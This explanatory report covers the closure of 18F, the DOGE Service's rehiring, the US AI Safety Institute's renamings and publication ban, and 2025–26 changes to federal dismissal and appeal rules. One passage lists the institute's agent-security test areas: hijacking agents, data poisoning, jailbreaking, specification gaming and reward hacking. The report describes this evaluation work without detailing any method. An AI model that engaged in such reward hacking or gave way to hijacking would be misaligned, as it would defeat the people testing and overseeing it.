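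In early February 2025 Musk posted on X that 18F had been "deleted". Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran the GSA division that housed 18F, formally closed it by email at about 1am on Saturday 1 March. Employees appear to have lost access to their government email straight away, and they phoned one another through the night, according to FedScoop's *GSA shutters 18F, possibly leaving agencies in the lurch*. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) reported that about 85 people received notices, while Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) put the team at around 90.

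Shedd wrote that 18F was "non-critical" and that the administration had told GSA to cut "non-essential consulting". GSA's leaders were also trying to halve the agency's spending. The consulting argument was weak because GSA had defined non-essential consulting as contracts that merely produced a report, research, coaching or a similar product, and 18F built working software. The critical audits would have made a better case for closing 18F, but Shedd did not mention them. He said the decision came with "explicit direction" from the top of both GSA and the administration. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), his former staff pointed out that he had called 18F "the gold standard" of civic technology.

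GSA closed 18F through a formal layoff. Because the agency abolished the whole office, engineers lost their jobs along with everyone else, and neither the usual retention ranking nor 18F's permanent posts and longer terms protected anyone.

The former staff put up a website, 18f.org, to defend their record. On 28 May, 80 of them filed a class appeal with the MSPB. They argued that Musk and DOGE had unlawfully targeted them and that GSA had not followed the layoff rules (Heckman, 2025, *GSA shutting down 18F was ‘retaliation’ by DOGE, former staff claim*).

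If the staff counts are right, around nine in ten of those dismissed joined the appeal. Some may have wanted back pay or a ruling in their favour more than a job at GSA. But they sought reinstatement under the same president, which suggests that many would have kept working for this administration if it had let them do their old jobs. The 21 who left USDS, by contrast, had been offered different work.

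Carter Baxter, who had spent almost four years at 18F, predicted on LinkedIn that the government would "never be able to attract" such talent again. The DOGE Service was soon trying to recruit technologists.

### The DOGE Service starts hiring

By June 2025 the service was looking for developers and product specialists for two-year terms at $120,000 to $195,000 a year. Kelly and Elliott reported in WIRED's *DOGE Is on a Recruiting Spree* that it was approaching technologists who had worked in government, including some who had just left. Recruiters told one candidate who had accepted deferred resignation that they might still be eligible.

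Applicants had a screening call, a take-home test and two further interviews. For the test they had to build a tool for analysing federal regulations, which suited an administration that wanted to repeal many of them. But recruiters described projects similar to those of the old USDS: medical services for veterans, aid for disaster victims and the application form for student grants.

In July the service had 40 posts to fill, and its managers were asking staff to recommend designers and product specialists as well as engineers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The U.S. DOGE Service is still hiring* (2025). Five months earlier, it had dismissed designers and product managers, among others. Kate Green, who publishes We the Builders, an advocacy site set up in response to the federal cuts, complained that DOGE was trying to replace the people it had fired.

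Amy Gleason led the recruiting. She had worked at USDS during the Covid pandemic, and the White House named her acting administrator on the day of the 21 resignations. At a federal technology conference in late summer, she appealed for more engineers. She pointed out that a small team of engineers oversaw thousands of contractors at the Medicare and Medicaid agency, which she also advised. She told GovCIO Media & Research that she could sit through many meetings about modernisation without "a single engineer" in the room, and she listed recruitment as one of the service's four priorities.

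### Political vetting

Reports about how the government was choosing people worked against Gleason's appeals. Allwork.Space's *After Mass Layoffs, DOGE Now Pleads For Tech Workers* (2025), summarising a Federal News Network article, reported that political screening was discouraging candidates in a technology workforce that leans left. Sahil Lavingia, a former DOGE engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs, argued that such filters did not match the available talent.

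DOGE's disorganisation and secrecy disillusioned Lavingia, and he lost his post in May 2025 after talking to a reporter. He still took another government job later, according to Briefly's *Former DOGE Engineer Is Now Back in Government*.

The screening was part of a wider policy. Michigan Public (2025) reported in June that new guidance required federal applicants to write essays and gave priority to people committed to making government more efficient. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, was taking part in hiring discussions and wanted young recruits aligned with Trump's agenda.

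It is hard to say how many technologists this put off, because no one has published the number who withdrew from the DOGE Service's hiring process or declined an offer, and people who never apply leave no record. Kelly and Elliott reported in June 2025 that the service was struggling to recruit. Deterrence could explain this, but the service had also just lost most of the people whose contacts it might have used to find candidates.

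### Growth, and a return to older work

The service was still able to recruit. Defense One's *DOGE is no longer a 'centralized entity,' personnel chief says* (2025) put its staff at about 50 in November 2025, and Nextgov/FCW's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* (2026) reported about 70 in January 2026. FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026) reported that Chase Ausley, one of the service's directors, estimated 90 in April and expected close to 100 within about a month.

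| Date | Reported staff | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Over 160, or over 200 | Scripps News; Nextgov/FCW |
| 14 March 2025 | 79 | Scripps News |
| July 2025 | About 25 (one person's estimate) | Nextgov/FCW |
| November 2025 | About 50 | Defense One |
| January 2026 | About 70 | Nextgov/FCW |
| April 2026 | About 90 | FedScoop |

These figures are rough, and the March count may include some of Musk's arrivals. GAO's figures are consistent with the later part of the table. GAO identified 206 people who had held DOGE positions in the Executive Office of the President since the inauguration. At least 128 of them had left by the end of January 2026, leaving no more than 78.

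If the figures are accurate, the service grew by about 65 people in the nine months to April 2026, or seven a month. The original USDS hired 196 experts in its first two years or so, about eight a month. This comparison favors the original, because its figure counts everyone hired, while the newer one is growth after departures. A former employee had told Scripps News that the takeover was probably "the end of the digital service movement", which was too pessimistic judging by staff numbers alone.

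But a team of 90 can fill its posts even if most of the country's technologists would never consider applying. The team was also still only about half its former size. Ausley said it typically hired mid-career people with management experience. That sounds similar to the people it hired before, but no one has published a comparison of the two groups' skills.

In autumn 2025 the permanent staff were again modernising services at agencies such as Veterans Affairs and the State Department, much as USDS had done before DOGE. When Gleason advertised for recruits in January 2026, she cited online passport renewals and veterans' benefits. A former USDS engineer told Nextgov/FCW it was "laughable" to build a reputation on work from earlier years. When asked in April whether layoffs and contract cuts were still part of the mission, Ausley said the service was "really just focused on driving technology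 strategies for agencies".

### Did a new mission attract new people?

The cost-cutting mission did attract a different group. Musk's recruits included young engineers who had never worked in government, and some came as volunteers. Many left after Musk stepped back in May 2025, and others moved to agencies, including Luke Farritor and Edward Coristine, who took full-time jobs at GSA. By autumn the temporary organisation had only one or two people left.

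The permanent service began to grow while that group was shrinking. It was again recruiting with projects much like those of the old USDS, but its contracts still lasted two years and its top salary had barely changed. This suggests that the change of mission did more than the short contracts to drive people away in early 2025. However, the service also had a budget and vacancies to fill, which may explain the growth, and some recruits may have joined because they supported the administration.

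Personal networks also shaped who joined, as they had in 2014. Gleason had been chief product officer at two health companies founded by Brad Smith, an official from Trump's first term who was working with DOGE. Ausley had been a vice president at CareBridge, a portfolio company of the investment firm where Gleason had worked. People hired through contacts know someone who can vouch for the job, so political news may worry them less than it worries people who find the job through an advert.

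The temporary organisation ended on schedule on 4 July 2026. The DOGE Service remains because Trump's order set no end date for it, and GAO noted in August that it could continue some of the temporary organisation's work. In April the White House asked Congress for $35 million to run the service, according to E&E News, compared with the $45 million it sought for DOGE a year earlier. If the service keeps to two-year terms, anyone who joins after January 2027 will still be serving when the next president takes office, and will face the same uncertainty as staff did in January 2025.

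## The US AI Safety Institute after two renamings

The US AI Safety Institute, unlike 18F, was not shut down, and it was still testing advanced AI models in late 2026. But it lost three directors between February 2025 and July 2026, and in June 2026 officials told it to stop publishing its results. Candidates for jobs there therefore have to weigh leadership turnover and limits on publishing as well as the risk of dismissal.

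### What the institute does and whom it hires

The Biden administration created the institute in late 2023 and announced it at an international summit in Britain (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). It belongs to NIST, a Commerce Department agency of about 3,400 people that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute cannot require companies to do anything. AI developers voluntarily give it access to new models, and its staff test whether those models could, for example, help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon.

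NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six small teams. The Cyber and Chem/Bio teams look for dangerous capabilities in those fields, and the Frontier Assessment team evaluates American and foreign models. The Agent Security team looks for weaknesses in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, by trying to hijack them. The Applied Systems team measures how AI performs in real workplaces, and the Partnerships team manages agreements with AI companies and universities.

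This work requires software engineers, AI researchers, and specialists in cybersecurity and biology, many of whom AI companies also want to hire. The institute employs only US citizens, and they must work in person in Washington or San Francisco, although NIST advertised at least one institute post as remote in 2024. In a notice for an Agent Security researcher, NIST required a confidential financial disclosure and drug testing. Any of these conditions could deter a candidate who wasn't worried about politics or job security.

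The institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the US institute's funding for the year at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. By that count, the British institute has almost six times the funding, along with more than three times the staff. The two funding comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

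NIST's careers page lists no headcount for the institute, but the institute's budget limits its size. If it spent its whole $10 million on salaries at the top of its 2026 pay range, $197,200, it could employ about 50 people, with nothing left for computing.

### The forecast cuts and the actual ones

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving. In the part of her farewell post that Meyer quotes, she praises the team's expertise and does not criticize the new administration. NIST had also just lost its director.

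On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and well over half the staff working on the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. It also described the institute as "gutted", a plausible forecast because the institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. Some NIST employees had already received verbal notice that day, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that officials had not yet settled the final number.

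On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about a seventh of the number forecast. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same figures. Neither outlet said how many of the other 31 worked at the institute. If Axios was right about technical staff, the institute lost no model testers in that round, though it may have lost other staff.

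It is not clear why the number fell so far. A federal judge had just ruled that OPM could not order other agencies to dismiss staff, and OPM had told agencies it was not requiring them to. That left the decision more clearly with the Commerce Department. Its new secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing three weeks before the reports.

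The forecast may have deterred applicants even though it was mostly wrong. A March commentary in Lawfare cited the 497 planned dismissals as a threat to the government's whole AI recruitment drive. An engineer who read that the institute was "gutted" had little reason to check its vacancies a few months later. Employees faced at least 12 days of uncertainty, and roughly 420 of the people on the reported list kept their jobs, at least for the time being.

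### Two new names, one new remit

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that standards would no longer limit innovators. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute would still test models and write guidelines, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would now also oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered a burden on American companies.

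That changed the institute's emphasis. In March 2024 Kelly had described a programme focused on reducing the risks of AI models, including ways to mark AI-generated content so people could recognise it. Someone who had joined to work on that might reasonably have felt that the job had changed. An expert in cyberattacks or biological weapons would have noticed much less difference. Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias and disinformation.

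The institute's duties then grew. The administration's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks, including national security testing and analysis of foreign competition. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. NIST also lists an agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI. Musk's company xAI had not joined the other AI developers that signed up to work with the institute in early 2024, but by May 2026 xAI, Google and Microsoft all had testing agreements with it. That month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about those agreements without explanation, according to Transformer, but the testing continued.

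The second renaming, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), seems to have changed little except vocabulary. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the change extends beyond the institute. NIST's general page on AI, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, and the National Science Foundation has a similar page titled *Super Intelligence*. NIST updated its pages on 30 September 2026, so the new name probably dates from about then.

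The Agent Security team's listed duties barely changed with the new name. Under the old name, NIST's job notice listed hijacking, data poisoning, jailbreaking and "specification gaming", in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but not their purpose. Under the new name, the list is the same except that it ends with "reward hacking", a closely related problem. An engineer on the team could have been doing the same work on 1 October as on 29 September.

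### Directors who did not last

Leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the institute, but replaced him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still completing onboarding. According to Transformer, the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days after he started, partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic.

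The hostility stemmed from a dispute earlier in the year. Gizmodo reported that the administration had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

Burns is one of the few people from an AI company whose decision about a job at the institute is public, and instability did not deter him from accepting the post more than a year after the mass dismissals. His acceptance counts against the idea that qualified people will no longer consider federal work. But the government then removed him, which gave other researchers a new reason for caution, particularly if they had worked for Anthropic. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so ruling out former employees of one of them would noticeably reduce the number of experienced candidates.

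Fall had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, according to MeriTalk. He resigned in July 2026 after three months. The Commerce Department gave CyberScoop no details about why he left, but an official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Axios also reported that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head and still held both jobs in November.

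If Fall's appointment was temporary from the start, his departure is weak evidence of conflict. The long vacancy matters more to a recruit than the departure does. A change of director does not affect an engineer's pay or appeal rights, but it can change which projects go ahead. In August, no one could have told a candidate for certain who would be setting priorities a year later.

### The end of public reports

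In June 2026 the administration told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presented publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge.

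Reports differ on how much the ban covers. Budd (2026) described it as applying to findings from tests of the most advanced models, while ABC News reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research altogether.

The wider version would be a serious change for scientists. NIST's December 2025 advertisement for an AI research scientist listed "research papers for publication" among the team's products. Someone hired through it might have been in the job for only a few months when the instruction came. Researchers use published papers to show other employers what they can do, so papers matter especially to people who expect to leave after two to four years. AI companies also keep some research secret, but they pay much more.

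The institute's private advice also seems to have had limited influence. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the institute appears to have tested the model concerned days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer found that the tests had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders. It also noted that Anthropic's published safety report on those models, and OpenAI's on GPT-5.6, credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American one with none. This may understate the American institute's work, because it could have reported flaws privately.

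### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute, according to Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

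In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its offices. According to NIST's careers page, as updated at the end of September, the institute officially reported to NIST's director.

Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that such institutions should rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who serve the public. The publication ban strengthens this concern because one of the officials who reportedly imposed it would also be one of the two supervising the institute's senior staff. Changes to the findings are also harder to detect if no one outside government can read them.

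Others think that the link could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Its small part in the decision about Anthropic's models supports the argument about prominence, since good test results are of little use if the people making decisions do not see them. Britain offers some support too, as the chief technology officer of its institute, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer credits the British institute with more influence across government than the American one, although it has no direct regulatory powers either. The extra money has yet to appear, and in November the American institute's annual allocation was still $10 million.

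The two readings are compatible, because the institute could gain influence inside the government while losing the freedom to contradict it in public. Which matters more to a recruit depends on why they want the job. A cybersecurity specialist who hopes to brief senior officials might find the new arrangement attractive, while an academic who wants to publish impartial measurements probably would not.

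The institute's independence was already limited before 2026. Congress has never written its responsibilities into law, so every administration has been able to redirect it. In 2026, officials began using that power to stop publication and bring the institute's leaders closer to the president's staff.

### What is known about recruitment

The institute recruited actively during its first year under the CAISI name. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), posted on 3 February, offered $121,785 to $197,200, only about 1% more than the range offered in December. NIST also advertised jobs studying agent security and offensive hacking, and sought a scientist for the Applied Systems team, a manager to handle relations with AI companies, and someone to test biological models. Together, the notices covered the work of all six teams.

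Most of them used direct-hire authority, on the ground that NIST faced "a severe shortage of candidates". That phrase is weak evidence of a political deterrent, because it is the legal justification for using the authority and describes whole occupations in which the government had struggled to recruit long before 2025.

The contract terms offered little security. The Agent Security notice kept the four-year limit of earlier adverts and said that a new employee might have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job would end automatically unless NIST certified in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". Good performance would not guarantee certification, because NIST could also consider the agency's needs and the government's goals. A researcher moving from San Francisco to Washington would have to accept that risk along with lower pay.

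Applicants for the cyber post needed a current top-secret clearance with access to classified intelligence, according to NIST. Most people with that clearance already work for the government, the armed forces or a contractor. They probably know the risks of federal employment better than a start-up engineer does, and may be less deterred by news reports. The requirement also excludes most people in the industry, whatever they think of the administration.

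By 30 September 2026 NIST's careers page listed every team as "not hiring at this time". The only opening it mentioned was a research associateship with Applied Systems, run through the National Academies, a body that advises the government on science. The page gives no reason. Money may have run short, or officials may have been waiting for a permanent director or for the White House to settle its plans. Technologists who still wanted to join had almost nothing to apply for, so a fall in applications after that date would be weak evidence that they had become less willing.

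The Associated Press reported that the institute had lost staff, but there is no public record of how many left, where they went or why. There are also no public figures for applications or rejected offers, so any deterrent effect on recruitment to the institute can only be inferred from the events that candidates could see.

Some evidence points the other way. In 2024, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* introduced the institute's leadership team, including Paul Christiano, who joined as head of AI safety. He had led work at OpenAI on model alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). He was still at the institute in July 2026, after the change of president, the threatened cuts and the first renaming. Transformer reported that people widely considered the institute's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.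 But, as at the cybersecurity agency, the fact that some people stayed is weak evidence that outsiders are willing to join.

The government also had too few AI experts for the work it wanted done. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argued in 2026 that officials rarely received detailed briefings on advanced AI because no team had the resources to answer their questions. IFP said the AI Action Plan had given this job to the renamed AI Safety Institute. The safety institute had a budget of $10 million, so the shortage would exist even if every suitable candidate were eager to apply.

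A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the institute's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million a year. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more funding and support. Transformer suggested that the stability of a legal mandate might help the institute attract talent. It probably would help attract candidates who fear that a future administration will close the institute, though a mandate alone would not stop a president from replacing its director. The extra money would also pay for new posts, so if applications rose, it would be hard to tell how much of the increase came from greater security and how much from the new jobs.

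## The new rules on dismissing federal employees

The institute warned that a new researcher's job would end after a year unless NIST certified that it should continue. This condition came from an executive order and now applies to most new permanent employees across the government. By September 2026 the administration had also removed appeal rights from about 8,000 senior career staff, taken other appeals away from the MSPB, and changed how agencies decide whom to lay off. Most of these rules make it easier for federal employees to lose their jobs, but the layoff rule could help recent recruits with good ratings keep theirs.

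### Probation no longer ends by default

President Trump signed Executive Order 14284, "Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service", on 24 April 2025, and OPM wrote it into regulations that June. Both are still in force. Previously, if the agency did nothing, a new employee became permanent when the probationary period ended. Now the agency must certify near the end of the period that the employee should stay, or the job ends.

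The June rule also gave agencies more reasons to dismiss people, as Federal News Network's *OPM tees up more changes for probationary federal employees* explains. Besides performance and conduct, an agency can consider its own needs and whether keeping the person would advance its goals. It no longer has to tell the employee why, only the date the dismissal takes effect, which can be the same day.

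An engineer with excellent reviews can therefore fail probation because the agency's priorities have changed. Under the new rule, an agency could repeat the dismissals of February 2025 without claiming that anyone had performed poorly. The dismissed employees would avoid a false record of poor performance, but they would also lose one of the arguments that helped the 2025 probationary employees in court.

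OPM based its case for change partly on a 2005 MSPB study and a 2015 Government Accountability Office report, which had found widespread problems in how agencies used probation. Some workforce experts agreed that probation needed reform, but told Federal News Network that the emphasis on dismissal missed the purpose of probation, which is to give agencies well-qualified staff.

According to OPM, the order also made the old appeal to the MSPB inoperative. The replacement did not start until 2 September 2026, so for more than a year, probationary employees who believed their agency had dismissed them for partisan reasons had no comparable appeal.

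### Career posts that agencies can end at will

Schedule Policy/Career goes much further, but affects fewer people. OPM's *Schedule Policy/Career* defines it as a category for non-political career posts that are "confidential, policy-determining, policymaking, or policy-advocating". President Trump created it as Schedule F in October 2020. President Biden did not implement it, and Trump revived it under the new name on 20 January 2025. OPM published the detailed regulation, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), on 6 February 2026, and it took effect on 9 March.

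Employees in the new category lose the rights to notice, to reply and to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board that career employees normally have after probation. They also cannot appeal being moved into the category.

Trump moved employees into Schedule Policy/Career on 3 June 2026 through Executive Order 14410, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), which lists the affected posts. The regulation alone had not moved anyone. According to Kupor's *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), the change took effect the same day, and agencies had a week to notify the affected employees. Some employees may therefore have lost their appeal rights several days before they heard about it.

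Under the order, an employee in the category loses severance pay if the agency states in its written notice that the dismissal is for poor performance or misconduct. But agencies must also set aside a separate pool of bonuses for outstanding work by these employees.

About 8,000 people in more than 4,800 positions changed status, according to FedAgent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*, and about 97% of the positions were at GS-15 or above. Those 8,000 people are roughly 0.4% of the civilian workforce and a sixth of the 50,000 that OPM first estimated. An official said in June that there were no plans to move more job titles, but that looked doubtful by mid-August, when Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that the department was looking for more posts to convert. An employee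 there described the effort as "moving relatively fast".

OPM says agencies must still fill these jobs on merit and may not use the category for loyalty tests, political discrimination or mass layoffs (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). They may dismiss someone only for performance, conduct, or reasons related to the job or mission. But the regulation leaves each agency to protect its employees through internal policies, so someone who thinks the agency has broken the rules may have to complain to that same agency.

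Three lawsuits against the category, all filed in early 2025, were still under way in June 2026. They depend largely on one phrase in federal law, which exempts posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from the usual dismissal procedures. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June, argues that Congress wrote the exemption for political appointees only. OPM replies that in 1990 Congress extended dismissal protections to most of the excepted service and chose to keep the exemption for policy posts.

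The Biden administration had adopted the narrower reading by regulation in April 2024, and the February 2026 rule repealed that regulation. A later administration could reverse the 2026 rule, so someone starting a four-year appointment in late 2026 cannot know which reading will apply when the appointment ends.

### Which technical jobs influence policy

The June order lists four position descriptions for NIST, which houses the institute, and all four are for policy advisers. The engineers and researchers who test AI models there therefore kept whatever protections they already had.

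The list includes senior technologists at other agencies. At the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a financial regulator, the chief data and AI officer, the chief information officer and the chief information security officer lost protections. The list also covers the Army's chief technology officer and a special projects lead in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Air Force entries include jobs that sound less senior, such as a data management specialist and eight position descriptions for operations research analysts, who use mathematical models to help commanders make decisions.

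A form from the earlier Schedule F effort gives a better idea of how officials apply the test. In it, the White House budget office proposed including the deputy administrator of the US Digital Service on the grounds that the person advised senior White House officials on "technical approaches" to delivering government services. This justification depended on whom the person advised, so a technologist could meet the test without writing any policy.

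OPM has drawn a similar line for scientists. According to AERA's *Trump Administration Issues Final Rule on “Schedule Policy/Career” Positions in Federal Government*, OPM expects the category to cover people who direct which projects an agency funds. But it said that many grantmaking jobs do not determine policy and that it would not recommend including them. By that standard, an engineer who builds or tests software should usually fall outside the category. The engineer's manager, who briefs political appointees and sets priorities, might fall inside it, so a technologist could lose protection by being promoted.

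Agencies may not be following that standard when they hire. In August 2026 the Partnership for Public Service found 137 federal job postings indicating that recruits would or might join Schedule Policy/Career. Its report *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* says that these included openings for electronics engineers, airport security officers and a rehabilitation counsellor for veterans, and that many were for positions the administration had not originally planned to reclassify, including entry-level and mid-level jobs. The administration had described the category as largely limited to the highest-ranking career staff below the Senior Executive Service.

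Some of those postings may be mistakes or precautions, since they say "may" rather than "will", and 137 is a small number for an employer of two million. But agencies seem to have much more freedom to create new posts in the category than to move existing ones into it, which only the president can do. The Partnership found no apparent requirement to report such posts in a standard form. An engineer who wants to know whether a job has appeal rights has to read the posting.

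### Appeals move from the MSPB to OPM

On 3 August 2026 OPM published four more rules, which took effect on 2 September. Government Executive's *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* explains that three of them moved appeals from the MSPB to OPM. These three rules cover dismissals during probation, layoffs, and "suitability" decisions, in which the government finds someone's character or past conduct unfit for federal work. The fourth changed how agencies rank employees in a layoff. The MSPB still hears appeals from most permanent employees dismissed for poor performance or misconduct.

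An August guide for agencies (OPM 2026) gives an employee 30 days after losing the job to appeal. The agency then has 30 days to state its reasons and hand over its complete record, and the employee has 15 days to reply. OPM aims to decide within another 60 days in a probation case and 120 days in a layoff case. If every stage took the maximum time, a first decision would come 135 days after a dismissal or 195 days after a layoff.

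OPM staff normally decide cases from the documents alone. The employee has no general right to a hearing, but staff must hold one if a disputed fact depends on whether a witness is telling the truth. The OPM director can reopen a decision before it becomes final. Once it is final, the employee cannot take the case to a federal court, according to Government Executive.

Probationers can appeal on very few grounds. They must prove that the agency dismissed them for partisan political reasons or because of their marital status, or that it skipped the required steps when dismissing them over something that happened before they were hired. OPM does not allow discovery, so they cannot demand documents or testimony from the agency. If they win, OPM can order the agency to reinstate them with back pay and cover their legal fees.

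Someone on a two-year digital-service term in the excepted service usually cannot appeal to OPM against dismissal during the trial period, because the only excepted employees who can are those hired through a particular programme for veterans. People on these terms lose little under the new rules, since the old appeal did not cover most of them either.

OPM's main argument for the change is that it will make appeals faster. Its director, Scott Kupor, wrote that appeals at the MSPB took many months and sometimes years, which was bad for employees as well as agencies. OPM points out that the board resolved only 55.8% of its cases within 120 days in the 2025 financial year. But the backlog came from a shortage of members, which in 2025 began after Trump fired one of them, Cathy Harris. OPM's own deadlines were also only targets when it published them.

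The legal argument is stronger. In its February proposal on layoff appeals, OPM (2026) noted that Congress had never given laid-off employees a right to appeal to the MSPB. OPM's regulations had created that right, as the board had accepted, so OPM could change it. Raymond Limon, a former board member, disagrees. He told Government Executive that in 1980 Congress let diplomats take layoff appeals to the MSPB, which suggests it assumed other employees already could.

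Limon's broader objection is that the agency that writes personnel policy should not also judge disputes about it, which is why the MSPB was created. A federal court found that OPM had unlawfully directed the dismissal of thousands of probationers in 2025, and if OPM did that again, the people dismissed would have to appeal to OPM.

OPM says it will keep its adjudicators apart from anyone involved in a disputed dismissal and forbid private discussion of the case. It also sends appeals by its own employees to an administrative law judge, which suggests that it recognizes the conflict of interest when it is the employer. It has no similar arrangement for cases in which it has told another agency what to do.

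### Layoffs now favour performance

The fourth rule is the most likely to help young technologists. OPM says it gives performance priority over tenure and length of service when agencies decide whom to keep. According to FedManager's *Trump Administration Moves to Prioritize Performance in Federal Layoffs*, the version proposed in March 2026 would base each employee's score on their last three annual ratings, with seven points for "Outstanding" and none for "Minimally Successful" or "Unacceptable". The law still requires agencies to give some weight to tenure, veterans' preference and length of service.

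This reverses the old order, so an outstanding recent recruit who has finished probation can now outrank a long-serving colleague with middling ratings.

A separate OPM plan could reduce this advantage. A week before the layoff proposal, OPM outlined a cap on how many employees could receive top ratings, MeriTalk reported. On a team of strong engineers, some might then get a lower rating, and fewer points in a layoff, than they would have earned elsewhere.

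The new ranking also leaves out many recent recruits. According to Kupor's *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (2026), agencies must exclude employees on initial probation and some on short fixed terms, so these employees cannot use good ratings to outrank anyone. The exclusion probably also makes it harder for future probationers to argue that their dismissals were really layoffs, as those from Homeland Security and the Interior Department are doing.

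Democracy Forward, a legal group involved in one of the lawsuits over Schedule Policy/Career, submitted comments urging OPM to withdraw the proposal. It argued that objective factors such as tenure help prevent favouritism and stop agencies using layoffs as a pretext. The argument has some force, since a manager can lower an employee's rating but not their years of service. However, the old ranking often protected weaker employees over better ones who had arrived later.

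Layoffs may also become more common. In its February proposal, OPM said that agencies had used them less than one would expect, partly because appeals were a burden. If OPM is right, making appeals less burdensome will lead to more layoffs. A young engineer would then be safer in any one layoff but might face more of them.

### An AI specialist hired in October 2026

Suppose an AI specialist who is not a veteran takes a permanent job in the competitive service in October 2026. The table compares what would happen if the agency dismissed the specialist in month ten or conducted a layoff in year three.

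| | Under the rules of January 2025 | Under the rules of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Month ten:** what the agency must tell the specialist | The date and a written explanation | The date |
| Who hears an appeal | An MSPB judge, then the board, then a federal court | OPM staff, then possibly OPM's director |
| **Year three:** rank in a layoff | Below every career employee doing similar work | Mainly according to recent ratings |
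| Who hears an appeal | An MSPB judge, with a hearing on request, then the board, then a federal court | OPM staff, usually on documents alone, then possibly OPM's director |

In July 2027 the agency dismisses the specialist without giving a reason. The specialist suspects that a manager objected to a political post on social media, but has 30 days to appeal and may have to do so before seeing any explanation. The agency must then provide its reasons and records, and the specialist can add new allegations based on them. The specialist cannot demand private messages between managers that the agency left out of the file, and OPM could look for them but does not have to.

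In January 2025 the specialist would have had an explanation to challenge from the start, and could have sought documents and questioned the manager before an independent judge. The case would still have been hard to win, because the old rules also required the specialist to prove a partisan motive. At month ten, therefore, the new rules remove a fairly weak protection, which matters most to someone with a genuine complaint of political bias.

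Suppose instead that the agency certifies the specialist, who then earns outstanding ratings. In March 2029, two months into the next president's term, the agency cuts one of three AI posts. The other two employees each have more than ten years' service and average ratings. Under the old rules, the specialist would have lost the job, and an appeal would have failed if the agency had ranked everyone correctly. Under the new rules, one of the other two would probably lose their job instead.

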